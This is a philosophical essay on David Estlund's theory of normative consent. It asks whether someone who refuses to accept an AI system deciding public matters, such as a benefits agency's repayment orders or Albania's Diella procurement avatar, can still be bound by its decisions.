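# Normative consent and whether refusing AI delegation could be wrongful

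## What authority is, and what it means to hand public decisions to AI

Political authority is the power a state claims when it tells people to pay a tax or repay a benefit and holds that they therefore have a duty to do so. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether states have this power and where it could come from. The use of artificial intelligence in government adds a new case, in which an AI system finds that someone owes the state money, no official makes the decision, and the person rejects the arrangement. Can the decision still bind that person because it was wrong to reject the arrangement?

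The idea that refusing to delegate public decisions to AI could be wrongful draws on a view the philosopher David Estlund calls normative consent. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), he argued that a person who wrongly refuses to consent to an authority can still be under it. He discusses states and ordinary dealings between people, not AI, so any conclusion about AI extends his argument, and he might not accept it.

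### Authority and legitimacy

Authority, in the sense relevant here, is the moral power to create a duty to act by commanding the act. If a passer-by shouts at a driver to slow down near a school, the shout doesn't create the driver's duty to slow down, because the driver already had it. Someone with authority over the driver could create a duty that did not exist before the order.

Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing commands. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) adds that this permission must come from the process that produced the commands, and he uses taxation to distinguish legitimacy from authority. If the state's demand for tax does nothing to make paying a moral duty, the state lacks authority over that matter. If the state wrongly jails someone for not paying, it acts illegitimately. A person can have a duty to follow a command even if no one is permitted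 to enforce it. For example, a hiker who has promised to follow a friend's directions on a mountain should follow them, but the friend may not drag her up the path.

Other writers use the words differently, which causes much confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consent theory as a view about when authority is "legitimate", and includes the duty to obey in the meaning of that word. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, apply legitimacy to any power to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. Their standard therefore covers a cancelled payment as well as an order to pay. When they call an automated system illegitimate, they mean that those who control it are not entitled to that power. This leaves open whether the people subject to the system may ignore its orders.

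Authority also extends to some mistaken decisions. Estlund imagines a tax law that charges him more than is just, though not so much that he cannot live decently. A properly working democracy passed it after open debate, in which others heard his objections and answered them badly. He thinks the law still binds him, within limits he does not try to specify. Error tolerance matters a great deal for AI because people could have a duty to obey a system that is sometimes wrong, just as they can have a duty to obey a fallible legislature. If every error cancelled the duty, authority would be little more than advice that people should follow when it is good.

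### Consent theory and the people it leaves unbound

The traditional account of where authority comes from is consent theory, the view that no one is under another's authority without having consented to it. Estlund breaks it into three clauses:

- Without consent there is no authority (the libertarian clause).
- Consent to authority establishes authority (the authority clause).
- Consent fails to establish authority under certain nullifying conditions (the nullity proviso).

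The authority clause is widely accepted, and not only by consent theorists. Someone who freely joins a ship's crew, for example, has to follow the captain's reasonable orders. The nullity proviso is familiar too. If a man agrees to lend his car because the borrower has threatened to kill him, his consent is null. It lacks its usual moral effect, so the borrower still may not take the car. Deception or ignorance can also make consent null. Estlund suggests that consent to lend a car is arguably null if the owner doesn't know that the borrower has no driving licence.

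Only the libertarian clause is controversial, and Estlund finds the usual arguments for it weak. One appeals to natural freedom, but if that means no adult is under authority without accepting it, the argument just repeats the clause. Another, which he takes from David Hume, starts from the rough equality of human strength and intelligence. That equality would at most rule out authority based on natural superiority, leaving open every other basis besides consent. Estlund's objections remove some support for the clause but don't show that it is false, and a consent theorist may reasonably reply that it never needed an argument.

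A more pressing problem is that the theory leaves few people under any state's authority, because most have never consented to their government. John Locke tried to solve this by holding that people consent simply by enjoying the benefits of the state. Estlund objects that people could then consent without realizing it, even though the point of requiring consent was to give them control over whether they come under authority. In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch describes a dilemma: consent so implicit that people may not notice giving it is no substitute for real consent, and hardly anyone has given a more explicit kind. The philosopher A. John Simmons concludes that hardly anyone is under political authority if consent theory is right. In a later chapter, *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund grants that this might still be true, even though it is an unwelcome result.

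Under consent theory, someone who objects to AI decisions is not bound by them, because they never agreed to the AI system. But for the same reason, they are not bound by the human official's decisions or by most of the law. An objector who accepts the official's decisions and rejects only the AI's needs a different argument.

A government could not easily close this gap by asking people for their consent. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that valid consent must be informed and voluntary, and that consent to automated decisions is often neither. People often do not know that a system is in use, and many could not understand how it works even with a good explanation. A defendant whose court uses a risk-scoring tool cannot take the case to a different court. Poorer people tend to have fewer alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be voluntary. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that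 consent can at best legitimate low-stakes automated decisions. That seems right for public benefits, where claimants need the money and usually have only one agency to deal with.

### How much of the decision the AI system makes

"AI in government" covers arrangements that differ in who settles the matter, and an objection to one need not reach another. It helps to separate three grades:

1. Advice to an official. The system produces a score, a summary or a draft, and an official decides.
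2. Decision with human review. The system's output takes effect unless an official changes it, whether in a routine check or on appeal.
3. Decision without human review. The system's output takes effect and no official has the job of reconsidering it.

AI delegation is an arrangement in which an AI system, not an official, settles public decisions about people. In this strict sense, it begins at the second grade. A dissenter is a person subject to such an arrangement who refuses to accept it, or would refuse if asked.

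The grades overlap in practice. If an official signs every recommendation because there are hundreds a day and no time to read the files, the arrangement is closer to the second grade than its official description suggests. A right of appeal that takes two years to use may also offer little protection. The grade depends on whether an official has the time, information and power to decide differently, which the rules alone don't determine.

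When an agency issues an order that its system produced, the agency is the one claiming that the recipient has a duty to comply, so none of this requires believing that software has authority. The dispute is about whether orders made this way carry the agency's authority.

Even a tool that only gives advice can shift power. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss COMPAS, which gives judges in the United States a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. The judge still decides, but Northpointe, its developer, gained influence that the state had previously held over detention decisions, and judges began relying on a calculation that is hard to inspect.

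Albania has gone furthest in announcing something stronger. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* recounts that in September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI-generated avatar, as the country's new "minister" for public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and works. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's online services platform, e-Albania. Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, and the government gave no details of any human oversight. Taken literally, Rama's announcement would describe AI delegation, quite possibly of the third grade.

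Rama's later statements are more modest. In a speech for the thirtieth anniversary of Albanian public procurement, on the website of the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, he said that much of the workflow no longer involved human intervention, but that the competent commission would still make the final decision using the information Diella provides. The timetable has also slipped. In October 2025 Rama was aiming for an AI procurement system in 2026, as Periskopi's *Rama* (2025) reported. By the summer of 2026 he was telling civil servants, in a speech published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers (2026), that a model able to run procurement "from A to Z" would begin testing in mid-2027 and be fully operational in 2028. Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026) reported the same plan on 3 July.

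The most recent version dates from 17 November 2026, when Rama presented a new model of centralized procurement. AI will analyse risk, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that a second system, Gjoni, will join Diella. Rama also rejected the early claim that the process would be closed off on Diella's screen, and repeated a promise from his anniversary speech that people will be able to check it by hand. On the government's account, then, the "minister" gives advice, but that account comes from the prime minister, not from an audit. The commission may have less to decide than its title implies if it sees only what Diella has collected and sorted.

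### Dana and the benefits agency

A simpler case will make the arguments easier to test. The following one is invented, figures included.

A benefits agency decides 1,000,000 cases a year. Its officials get 10% of them wrong and take eight months to decide each one. The agency proposes to hand the decisions to an AI system that takes a day per case and got 5% wrong in testing. If the test result holds in real use, the number of wrong decisions falls from 100,000 a year to 50,000. But some of the people who receive those 50,000 wrong decisions would have received a correct one from the officials.

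The agency acts on these decisions by ordering people to repay money and by stopping payments. A repayment order is a command, and whether the recipient has a duty to obey it is a question of authority. Stopping a payment is an imposition, because it takes effect whether or not the recipient cooperates. The question there is whether the agency may do it.

Dana, whose benefits the agency decides, refuses to accept the system. She denies that an AI system should decide such cases at all, though she may also think it got her own case wrong.

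### What Dana might be refusing

Dana might reject the authority of the state as a whole, in which case the AI system is only the latest thing she does not feel bound by, or she might accept the state's authority but reject this transfer of decisions to the AI system.

If Dana accepts the state's authority, she may have less room to object than she thinks. Suppose the legislature has passed a lawful statute that lets the agency automate its decisions. Legislatures often reassign decisions, say from a local tax office to a central one, and nobody supposes that each taxpayer must agree before the new office's assessments count. If the state's laws already bind Dana, the automation statute plausibly binds her in the same way, without new consent. She would have to repay even if she thought, correctly, that the statute was unwise. The state's existing authority would already explain her duty,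 so there would be no need to appeal to normative consent.

Stone and Mittelstadt would disagree with part of this. They assume that people who already hold a power legitimately need no new justification to automate it, so an employer with a lawful power to hire may screen applicants with software. But they argue that automation often creates new power relations, either because outside developers begin making policy choices or because the existing decision-makers can now do different things. They think these new relations must be legitimated separately. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that AI creates any such requirement. He argues that governments use it within systems that are already coercive, or that it does not make the coercion more pervasive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the problem is instead who holds power over whom, and what kind of power it is.

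I think they have the stronger argument where a contractor quietly sets the rules. A private firm that decides how much evidence counts as proof of overpayment exercises a power over Dana that no one voted to give it.

 

The objection is weaker where the statute itself names the system, sets the rules it applies and makes the agency answerable for the results. Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic authorization is the most promising way to legitimize automated power, and such a statute comes close to providing it. Their argument is also about permission to wield power, so even where it succeeds, it does not show that Dana has no duty to comply with a repayment order.

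According to a chapter on the *public conception of political authority*, an official has legitimate authority when acting "in our name", under rules that reflect the perspective of citizens. On this view, even if the statute is carefully written, Dana could accept the legislature's authority and still ask whether an AI system's decision can count as one that citizens make together. The answer probably depends on how much discretion the system has. Using it to apply a published income threshold seems no less public than using a calculator, but a decision is harder to call ours if the system judges Dana's honesty on grounds that no citizen could state.

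So whether Dana's refusal is wrongful matters most where the state's existing authority does not settle her case. That authority may be in doubt, because the government is undemocratic or because Simmons is right that any state binds few people. Or it may be sound but not extend to her case, because the agency adopted the system without a statute or because the statute exceeds the limits that Estlund says authority must have. In such cases the agency cannot answer Dana by pointing to duties she already has. It would have to show that she was wrong to refuse and that a wrongful refusal leaves her under its authority.

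## How a wrongful refusal could leave a person bound

Even if the agency could show that Dana was wrong to refuse, it isn't obvious why that should give her a duty to obey. People often act wrongly and still get the result they intended. A father who sells the family home out of spite, for example, has still sold it. Dana's refusal might likewise be wrong and still keep her outside the agency's authority.

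Estlund starts from the fact that people have many duties whether or not they agreed to them. Anyone who can easily help an injured stranger should do so, and anyone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's window should fix it. Consent theorists can accept this, but they make an exception for the duty to obey, which they think people acquire only by agreeing to it. Estlund argues that this exception is lopsided.

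### Consent has to meet standards and refusal doesn't

Consent theory's nullity proviso sets standards that consent has to meet before it creates a duty to obey, but the theory sets none for refusal. Under the theory, a person who refuses out of spite or laziness is still free of authority.

There may be a good reason for this asymmetry, so it proves nothing by itself. A person has to be sober and reasonably well informed to sign a binding contract, but not to turn one down, because only signing changes what she owes. A consent theorist could defend the asymmetry about authority in the same way.

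How much trouble the asymmetry causes depends on why consent sometimes fails. On what Estlund calls the hardline view, consent fails only when it does not accurately express the person's will. Threats and serious mistakes nullify consent for that reason, but trivial mistakes may not. For example, an owner who lends out a car without knowing that the borrower will retune the radio has probably still consented to the loan.

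The moderate view adds conditions for valid consent that don't depend on what the person wants. The usual example is slavery. Someone might understand exactly what it involves, want it, and sign the papers freely. A hardliner has to accept that her owner now has complete authority over her, but a moderate can deny this, because the moderate view holds that some consent is null, however sincere. Estlund thinks most major consent theorists were moderates, since they held that people have some rights they cannot give away.

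His own proposal is that a refusal of authority can be null because it is morally wrong. Like the rule against slavery contracts, this condition applies whether or not the person means what she says. Hardliners can consistently reject it, because they never let morality override a sincere choice. Moderates cannot reject it as easily, because they already think morality can cancel sincere consent and so need to explain why it can never cancel a sincere refusal.

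A moderate might answer that the rule against slavery contracts protects people's freedom, whereas cancelling Dana's refusal would take some of hers away. But consent can also fail because it would harm others. If a man promises to obey a gang leader who will order him to rob people, his promise is null because of what it would do to the victims. Wrongful refusals can hurt other people too, so the moderate still has to explain why such harm can nullify consent but not refusal. The symmetry argument doesn't show that this can't be explained, and Estlund claims only that the argument gives his proposal "some standing".

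Dana could escape this part of the argument by taking the hardline view, because her refusal is sincere and on that view nothing else about it matters. But she would then have to accept that people can sign themselves into slavery, which is a lot to concede to avoid a benefits system.

### What a null refusal would do

When consent is null, the person is in the position she would have been in if she had validly refused. Estlund models null refusal on this, so that when a refusal is null, the person's position with respect to authority is the one she would have been in if she had validly consented. The word "validly" prevents a regress in which a null refusal might be equivalent to a null consent, which would be equivalent to a null refusal, and so on.

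This "as if" invites an old objection to social contract theories, that real people have no reason to care what they would have agreed to in an imaginary situation. Estlund replies that consent theorists rely on imaginary situations too. When a man agrees to lend his car because of a threat, they treat him as though he had never agreed. They could avoid the fiction by insisting that consent under threat isn't consent, but then Estlund could equally insist that a wrongful refusal isn't a refusal. He notes that people would say a man who promises to give away someone else's hat has still made a promise, only an invalid one. But he finds such points about wording inconclusive and hopes not to rely on them.

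But the comparison between null consent and null refusal has a weak point. Estlund warns that null consent proves only that no authority comes from that consent, since some other fact might still put the person under authority. By the same reasoning, a null refusal should prove only that the refusal isn't what keeps her free. She might still be free because nothing has put her under authority.

A club might admit a new member only if every existing member votes yes. If one member votes no out of prejudice and the chair strikes out his vote, the candidate is still one vote short. To admit her, the club would need a further rule that a struck-out "no" counts as a "yes".

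Estlund's definition of a null refusal works like that further rule. He uses "non-consent" for any absence of consent, so a person can be without non-consent only if she has consented. The logic is fine, but calling a refusal null then involves the moral claim that the refusal fails to protect the person and the further moral claim that she has the duties her consent would have given her. A consent theorist could accept the first claim and still ask where the duties come from, since the person has agreed to nothing.

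Even if both claims are true, the person still differs in some ways from someone who consented. The philosopher William Edmundson gave the example of a man who should have agreed to help a friend move house under the friend's direction, but didn't. It would be odd for the friend to treat him just like someone who had agreed. Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, accepts this but says his claim is only about authority. The friend might have been grateful if the man had agreed, but now has nothing to be grateful for. Similarly, the agency couldn't tell Dana that she had accepted the AI system, or accuse her of going back on her word. It could claim only that she has to obey the orders.

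### Joe and the flight attendant

The main support for both claims is an example. A plane has crashed, and a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured says to a passenger called Joe, "You! I need you to do as I say!" Estlund asks readers to suppose that the attendant has no authority over Joe yet. In particular, boarding the plane did not count as agreeing to obey her, because people can't consent without realizing it.

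In a wide range of circumstances, it would be wrong for Joe not to agree. If he refuses anyway, consent theory allows that he may have other duties, presumably including a duty to help the injured, but it implies that the attendant's instructions do not themselves give him a duty to follow them. A decent passenger who agrees comes under her authority, while Joe avoids it because, as Estlund puts it, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Anyone who finds this implausible should conclude that Joe is under her authority despite his refusal, and that consent theory is therefore false.

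One could object that the flight attendant has only leadership, so Joe should follow her while she leads well but can stop when she gets something wrong. Estlund agrees that she would have no authority if Joe could disobey whenever he found an order at all defective, so he adds an error to the story. She orders Joe to fetch bandages from what is left of the overhead compartment, and Joe correctly believes that it would be wiser to secure fresh water first.

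Estlund thinks Joe should still get the bandages, unless the stakes are especially high. The attendant is making a mistake, but she is in charge. This error tolerance has limits. Joe could refuse an order to leave a child in a burning cabin, but the attendant would still have authority over the bandages.

Mistaken orders are useful test cases because a correct order often tells people to do something they should do anyway. If a drowning swimmer shouts "Get in and help me!", a bystander who can safely do so ought to help. Estlund points out that the bystander would have the same duty if the swimmer had only yelled "I'm drowning!" The duty comes from the swimmer's need, and the shout only makes the bystander aware of that need.

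Edmundson's example comes closer to authority. George "Foghorn" Wilson, a former child actor with a booming voice, starts ordering people around after a plane crash. The survivors ought to do as he says, because his voice makes him easy to coordinate around. His commands matter here, since nobody would have to follow him if he just started singing. Estlund still denies that Foghorn has authority. Unlike a duty to obey the flight attendant, the duty to follow Foghorn lapses as soon as he points people in the wrong direction.

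Dana's case needs a test of this kind. Suppose she received $300 too much, and the AI system orders her to repay $340. She should repay the $300 whatever the system decides, because she owes it, so the order, like the swimmer's shout, doesn't create that duty. The other $40 tests the agency's authority. If she has to pay that too, at least until an appeal corrects the amount, then the order itself has created a duty. If she doesn't, the system is at most a good source of information about what claimants owe.

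Someone who doubts that the flight attendant has authority could explain the bandages example differently. In a wrecked plane, arguing over each order wastes time, and other passengers may be counting on Joe to do what she told him. Those are reasons to go along with small mistakes even if nobody is in charge. Estlund probably wouldn't mind this explanation. He says that if people clearly had to obey Foghorn even when he was wrong, this would involve more than coordination and would look like a kind of authority.

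But then the reasons for tolerating mistakes matter, and many of Joe's reasons come from the crash. Dana isn't in an emergency, so she has time to argue about $40 without anyone being hurt by the delay. The agency would need another reason for her to tolerate the error, perhaps that it could not operate if all claimants repaid only what they thought was right. So someone could agree with Estlund about Joe and still be unsure about Dana.

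### People whom nobody asked

The flight attendant asked Joe, but states hardly ever ask people whether they accept state authority, and an agency that buys new software is unlikely to ask each claimant. Someone who never had the chance to consent hasn't refused, so she can't have refused wrongly. Estlund calls this the opportunity objection. If the objection is correct, his theory explains very little about political authority, because it covers only people who turned down an actual offer.

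He replies with two versions of a case. In the first, someone gives Jodi the chance to consent to an authority. It would be wrong for her to refuse, and the refusal would be null, so she comes under the authority whichever answer she gives. The second version is the same except that nobody asks her. To show that Jodi is free in the second version, the objector has to explain what she lost by not being asked. She lost only a choice between consenting and refusing, and neither would have affected whether she came under the authority.

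This is a good reply to anyone who already accepts that a wrongful refusal is null. If Joe can't escape the flight attendant's authority by refusing, it would be strange if another passenger could escape it because the attendant never asked him.

It is still useful for an agency to ask people whether they accept an AI system, because some of them will answer with reasons. One claimant might explain that the agency has confused her records with her sister's for years, and that the new system would draw on the same files. Her refusal might be permissible, and the agency may have no other way of finding that out. If a person's refusal would have been both wrong and null, asking her doesn't change whether she is bound, but someone still has to establish which people are in that position.

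### The argument in nine steps

The philosopher Henry Richardson pressed the old objection about imaginary consent against normative consent, and in reply Estlund set out his reasoning in numbered steps. Four of them are assumptions, and one is a definition. Put more plainly, they are:

1. If a person's refusal of an authority is null, she is in the authority situation she would have been in if she had consented. (Definition)
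2. If she had consented, she would be under that authority. (Assumption)
3. So if her refusal is null, she is under that authority.
4. If her refusal is wrong, it is null. (Assumption)
5. So if she wrongly refuses, she is under that authority.
6. If nobody asked her, the fact that she hasn't consented keeps her free only if refusing would have kept her free. (Assumption)
7. So if refusing would have been wrong, the fact that she hasn't consented doesn't keep her free.
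8. It would have been wrong for a person living in a competent democracy to refuse its authority. (Assumption)
9. So a person living in a competent democracy is under its authority, whether or not she has consented.

A "competent" democracy here is one with some tendency to make good decisions, and Estlund adds that it must meet certain other conditions.

The problem with the club vote comes back between steps 7 and 9. Step 7 is only the claim that the person's silence doesn't keep her free of authority. Step 9 is the stronger claim that she is under authority, and reaching it requires something that puts her under that authority.

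Estlund's surrounding discussion contains a better version of step 6. He argues that being asked matters only if it would have given the person a real choice between being under the authority and being free of it. If it wouldn't have, a person nobody asked is in the same position with respect to the authority as a person who wrongly refused. By step 5, the person who wrongly refused is under the authority, so the person nobody asked is under it too. The conclusion follows with this version of step 6, and it is the version the two cases about Jodi support.

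The four assumptions still have to be true. They also have to be true of Dana, and Estlund didn't write any of them with an AI system in mind.

For Dana, step 2 becomes the claim that if she had accepted the AI system, she would have a duty to obey its repayment orders, including some mistaken ones. Estlund treats the general version as common ground and says his argument isn't meant for anyone who rejects it. Dana's version is less secure because her consent has to be valid, and Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that people in her position can give valid consent to automated decisions. So the argument has to be about a hypothetical Dana who understands the system and could realistically say no, and who already differs in those ways from the woman who gets the letter.

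The symmetry argument depends on the moderate view, but that view also leaves room for an objection to step 2. Moderates think that people can't consent to slavery, however much they want to. Someone might hold that people can't consent to judgment by a machine either, because nobody can give away the right to have a human being decide. Dana's consent would then be null, step 2 would be false of her, and it would no longer matter whether her refusal was wrong. This position seems hard to defend for a system that only calculates overpayments, since a benefits decision, unlike slavery, doesn't take over a whole life. It would be easier to defend for a system with much wider powers.

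According to step 4, Dana's refusal is null if it is wrong. Estlund doesn't think this is true of all wrongful refusals. He thinks a person can be wrong to refuse sex or the loan of a car and the refusal still counts, while a roommate who always vetoes the stereo eventually loses the veto. He limits the claim to authority, and he insists that normative consent gives nobody permission to do anything to anyone. So step 4 applies at most to the agency's order that Dana repay money, and not to its decision to stop her payments, which doesn't require her to obey.

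Dana's own protest complicates step 6. The agency never asked her, but her protest may count as a refusal. If it does, steps 1 to 5 are enough to cover her case. Most other claimants won't have protested, and many may not know that the system exists, so the agency would need step 6, or the better version of it, to claim authority over them.

The remaining step is step 8, which in Dana's case means that it would have been wrong to refuse the AI system. Estlund gives the agency almost no help here, because his assumption is about refusing the authority of a competent democracy, and an AI system isn't a democracy even when a democracy has paid for it. The agency would need its own reason why refusing is wrong, presumably starting from the shorter waits and the 50,000 fewer mistakes a year.

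Some philosophers would reject the argument at step 8 even for ordinary states. Simmons, as Estlund reads him, allows that a state might have authority over people without their consent if they needed to accept that authority to fulfil a moral duty, but he doubts that anyone ever has such a duty. Someone who shared that doubt could still agree with Estlund up to step 7, and would conclude that wrongful refusals of authority are null but that refusing a state's authority is hardly ever wrong.

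Step 8 also depends on when the imaginary offer takes place. Richardson asked why Estlund imagines people choosing before any state exists, when real people live in existing states. Estlund replies that people in an existing state have many other reasons to obey the law, such as the threat of punishment and the harm of disrupting what others are doing. He wanted an account of authority that didn't depend on those reasons. He concedes that an argument about founding a state might fail for an existing one, and he gives a separate argument for that case.

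Whether it would be wrong for Dana to refuse could depend on when the agency asks her. If it asks before the switch, she can refuse and leave the officials in place. If it asks a year later, the officials may have gone, and refusing could mean that nobody decides her case. Refusing might then be wrong, even if it would have been permissible earlier. But if only the later date counted, the agency could make refusal wrong by dismissing its staff first. It is fairer to judge her refusal as if the agency had asked before the switch, at least where the agency itself removed the alternative.

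### A provisional leap

Estlund calls normative consent a provisional leap and doesn't claim to have proved that wrongful refusals are null. When several critics complained that he had given little positive argument for the main parts of his theory, he largely agreed, writing that "where my commentators say there is not much argument, there is not much argument".

The idea is that a theorist may adopt an unproven claim if it would help the theory and there is no strong reason to think it false. She then works out what the theory would look like and, if the results are promising, studies whether the claim is true. Estlund compares this with the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who gave only modest support for a short list of attractive conditions before proving that no method of combining individual preferences into a social ranking can meet them all. Another comparison is with Darwin,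 who proposed natural selection without good evidence for any particular mechanism of inheritance.

Biologists eventually found the mechanism. It is harder to say what would show that wrongful refusals are null, other than more cases like Joe's and better answers to objections.

*Against Normative Consent* (2016), a critical article, traces the theory's appeal to its combination of two older approaches. Natural duty theories ground the duty to obey in moral requirements that don't depend on agreement, so they can apply to everyone. Consent theories apply to few people, but it is easy to see why someone who has consented should obey. If normative consent worked, it would apply as widely as natural duty and have the moral force of consent.

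But these attractions are not evidence that the theory is true, as Estlund recognizes. He contrasts the provisional leap with what he jokingly calls the flying leap, which is arguing that a claim must be true because it would make for a great theory.

An agency would be tempted by the flying leap because it would be very convenient if everyone who objected to its AI system were already under the system's authority. The agency might also process claims faster if objectors believed this. Neither fact gives Dana a duty to pay the extra $40. If the agency relies on normative consent to tell Dana she must pay, it is asserting the conclusion, not just exploring the idea as a philosopher might. She can reasonably ask it to defend all four assumptions first.

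## Whether the duty to consent explains anything

Joe has good reasons to accept the flight attendant's authority. People are hurt, she has the training, and somebody has to be in charge. But if those facts make it wrong for him to refuse, they might also be enough to give him a duty to obey her. Joe would then have to obey whether or not he should have consented, and Estlund's theory would not be needed to explain why.

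Estlund calls this the direct authority objection. Direct authority comes from the facts of the situation, without any appeal to actual or hypothetical consent. In his 2018 handbook chapter, *Normative Consent and Authority*, he also calls it the "bypass objection", because critics raise the same problem about hypothetical consent to other things, such as surgery. Gopal Sreenivasan called normative consent "otiose" for this reason, and Edmundson agreed that it explains nothing.

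### Grounds that have grounds of their own

One version of the objection relies only on logic. Suppose the facts of the crash guarantee that Joe has a duty to consent, and that duty guarantees that the attendant has authority. Then the facts of the crash guarantee her authority, and there is no need to mention consent. Estlund replies that one fact can guarantee another without explaining it. For example, winning a gold medal in gymnastics guarantees that the winner is strong, but it doesn't explain why she is strong.

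Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a better version in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She argued that what matters morally is "whatever it is about the thing that makes it worthy of consent", rather than the fact that a person would consent to it. Estlund sees two ways to read this. If being worthy of consent is part of what matters, Thomson is still relying on hypothetical consent. If only the underlying features matter, consent is irrelevant, and Joe has to obey because people are hurt and the attendant knows what to do.

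Estlund agrees that some facts must make it wrong to refuse consent, but he denies that those facts leave the duty to consent with nothing to explain. Something can explain a result even though it has an explanation of its own. If a driver loses her licence because she has too many penalty points, and she has the points because she kept speeding, then both the points and the speeding explain why she lost it. Similarly, Estlund can accept that the attendant has authority because of the crash, as long as the crash gives her authority by making it wrong for Joe to refuse consent. He takes no position on whether the crash is the deeper explanation.

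This shows only that the duty to consent could be part of the explanation. The duty might instead be like a letter warning the driver to slow down. Her speeding causes the letter as well as the penalty points, but she would lose her licence even without the letter.

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) offers a way to tell the difference. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological effect would occur with any of them, the substance's solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does. Enoch applies this to an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. She might have agreed because she feared death, loved life or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If doctors may treat her whichever reason she would have had, they may do so because she would have agreed.

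Estlund could try the same argument. Refusing authority might be wrong because of an emergency, as with Joe, or because of something the person said earlier. In one of Estlund's examples, Jen has told Len that she will do a chore on some Saturday soon, and he asks her to help clean the garage tomorrow and follow his instructions. If she has no other significant plans, she may have to agree. Perhaps Joe and Jen both come under authority because refusing would be wrong, even though it would be wrong for different reasons.

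But Enoch thinks normative consent is especially vulnerable to the objection. A doctor can ask what the patient would have agreed to without judging whether her reasons were good. Deciding whether Joe may refuse, however, requires weighing the injuries, the attendant's training and the burden on Joe, and the critic says these facts are enough by themselves to give the attendant authority. Enoch leaves open the possibility that all that matters is whether there are good enough reasons to consent, whatever they are. Estlund would then have to show that the duty to consent is what connects those reasons to authority.

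### Having to accept authority and already being under it

In his other reply, Estlund distinguishes the question of whether Joe must accept the attendant's authority from the question of whether he is already under it. Estlund states his principle in terms of refusing a "proposal of new authority", which makes sense only if the person isn't under that authority yet.

The questions do seem to have different answers in some cases. Suppose a village's volunteer fire brigade needs another driver for a dangerous summer. Petra is the only available person with the right licence, and she would refuse only because she finds the uniform ugly. It might be wrong for her to refuse. If she joins, the fire chief can order her to be on call on Saturday, but if he gives that order before she joins, she doesn't seem to have a duty to follow it. The facts that make it wrong for her to refuse to join haven't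 put her under his authority.

The example helps Estlund against the bypass objection, but it creates another problem for him. Petra seems to stay free of the chief's authority by refusing, even though she is wrong to refuse. It is harder to believe that Joe escapes the attendant's authority by refusing, but that makes it easier to suspect that he was under it all along. Estlund needs a case in which someone isn't already under an authority, wrongly refuses it, and comes under it anyway. In the handbook chapter he claims only that wrongful refusals of authority are null in at least some cases, so he could accept that Petra's refusal keeps her free of the chief's authority. He would then have to explain how she differs from Joe.

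His account of the state keeps the two questions further apart. He argues that promising to obey the law contributes to an important task, because it assures other people that the law will have general support. He doesn't base the duty to obey on what obeying itself contributes. A reason to give that assurance is not yet a reason to obey, so the critic can't simply leave the promise out of the explanation.

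However, someone who never promises gives other citizens no assurance, even if she should have promised, so the need for assurance doesn't explain why she must obey. To explain that, Estlund needs the claim that a wrongful refusal is null, which he adopted as a provisional leap. Consent is not superfluous here, but the explanation depends on that claim.

### Why an imaginary choice would matter

Richardson doubted that what someone would have chosen under imaginary conditions could matter to that person's actual duties. Enoch illustrates the worry with hypothetical water, since a glass that could have been on the table does not help a thirsty person.

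Estlund answers partly with his reply to the opportunity objection, that a person who complains that nobody asked her is also relying on an imaginary choice. He adds that saying she would have consented if she had acted permissibly is just another way of saying that refusing would have been wrong. So a critic who accepts that the wrongness of refusing is relevant can't object to the first statement just because it describes an imaginary choice.

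That still leaves the problem of the club vote, which is to explain what puts her under authority if her refusal doesn't count. In the handbook chapter, Estlund compares this to explaining why a man is bald. Nobody would normally explain it by saying that he couldn't prevent it. But if he could prevent baldness in everyone except himself, his inability to prevent his own would help explain it. Estlund argues that refusals usually do keep people free of authority, so pointing out that a wrongful refusal doesn't helps explain why she is under it.

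But even the man with this strange power lost his hair for some other reason, perhaps his genes. The critic can say that in Joe's case the other reason is the crash.

The philosopher Daniel Koltonski raised the related difficulty that consent changes a moral situation, while refusal typically leaves it as it was. Cancelling someone's consent therefore undoes that change, but cancelling a refusal doesn't seem to create one.

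In *Normative Consent and Authority* (2013), which shares its title with a later chapter by Estlund, he also argued that Estlund's theory is incoherent. According to Estlund, Joe's duties are the ones he would have had if he had consented. Joe's consent can make a difference in that imaginary situation only if authority there depends on consent, even though everything else relevant is the same as in the real crash. But two situations can't differ morally if they are alike in every other way. If Joe can come under authority without consent in the real crash, he can in the imaginary one too. So if the theory is true, the situation it relies on is morally impossible.

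Estlund replies that the situation only has to be logically possible. This seems right, since someone who thinks lying is sometimes permissible can still work out what people should do if it never were. Consent theorists and Estlund disagree about whether authority depends on consent, and each has to be able to describe the other's view. But a morally impossible situation can only help state Joe's duties, so Estlund still needs something else to explain why Joe has them.

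### What remains of the person's will

Part of the appeal of consent theory is that people come under authority only through their own choices. Estlund tried to keep some of this in his 2011 reply to his critics, where he proposed that nobody can have authority over a person without some connection to her willing it. He called this a quasi-voluntarist constraint. It is met if she would have accepted the authority if someone had asked her and she had acted permissibly, even if she never actually accepted it.

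Richardson wondered what idea of autonomy could support this constraint. Estlund declined to offer one. He thought it would be "false comfort" to say that the constraint respects autonomy, since someone could then ask what autonomy is and why it matters. He also admitted that his theory can put a person under authority against her will.

This leaves a very weak connection to the will. In his chapter *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund points out that if eating a sandwich were the only permissible thing to do, anyone who acted permissibly would eat one, but that wouldn't show she was hungry. Similarly, knowing that Joe would have consented if he had done the right thing may tell us nothing about what he wants.

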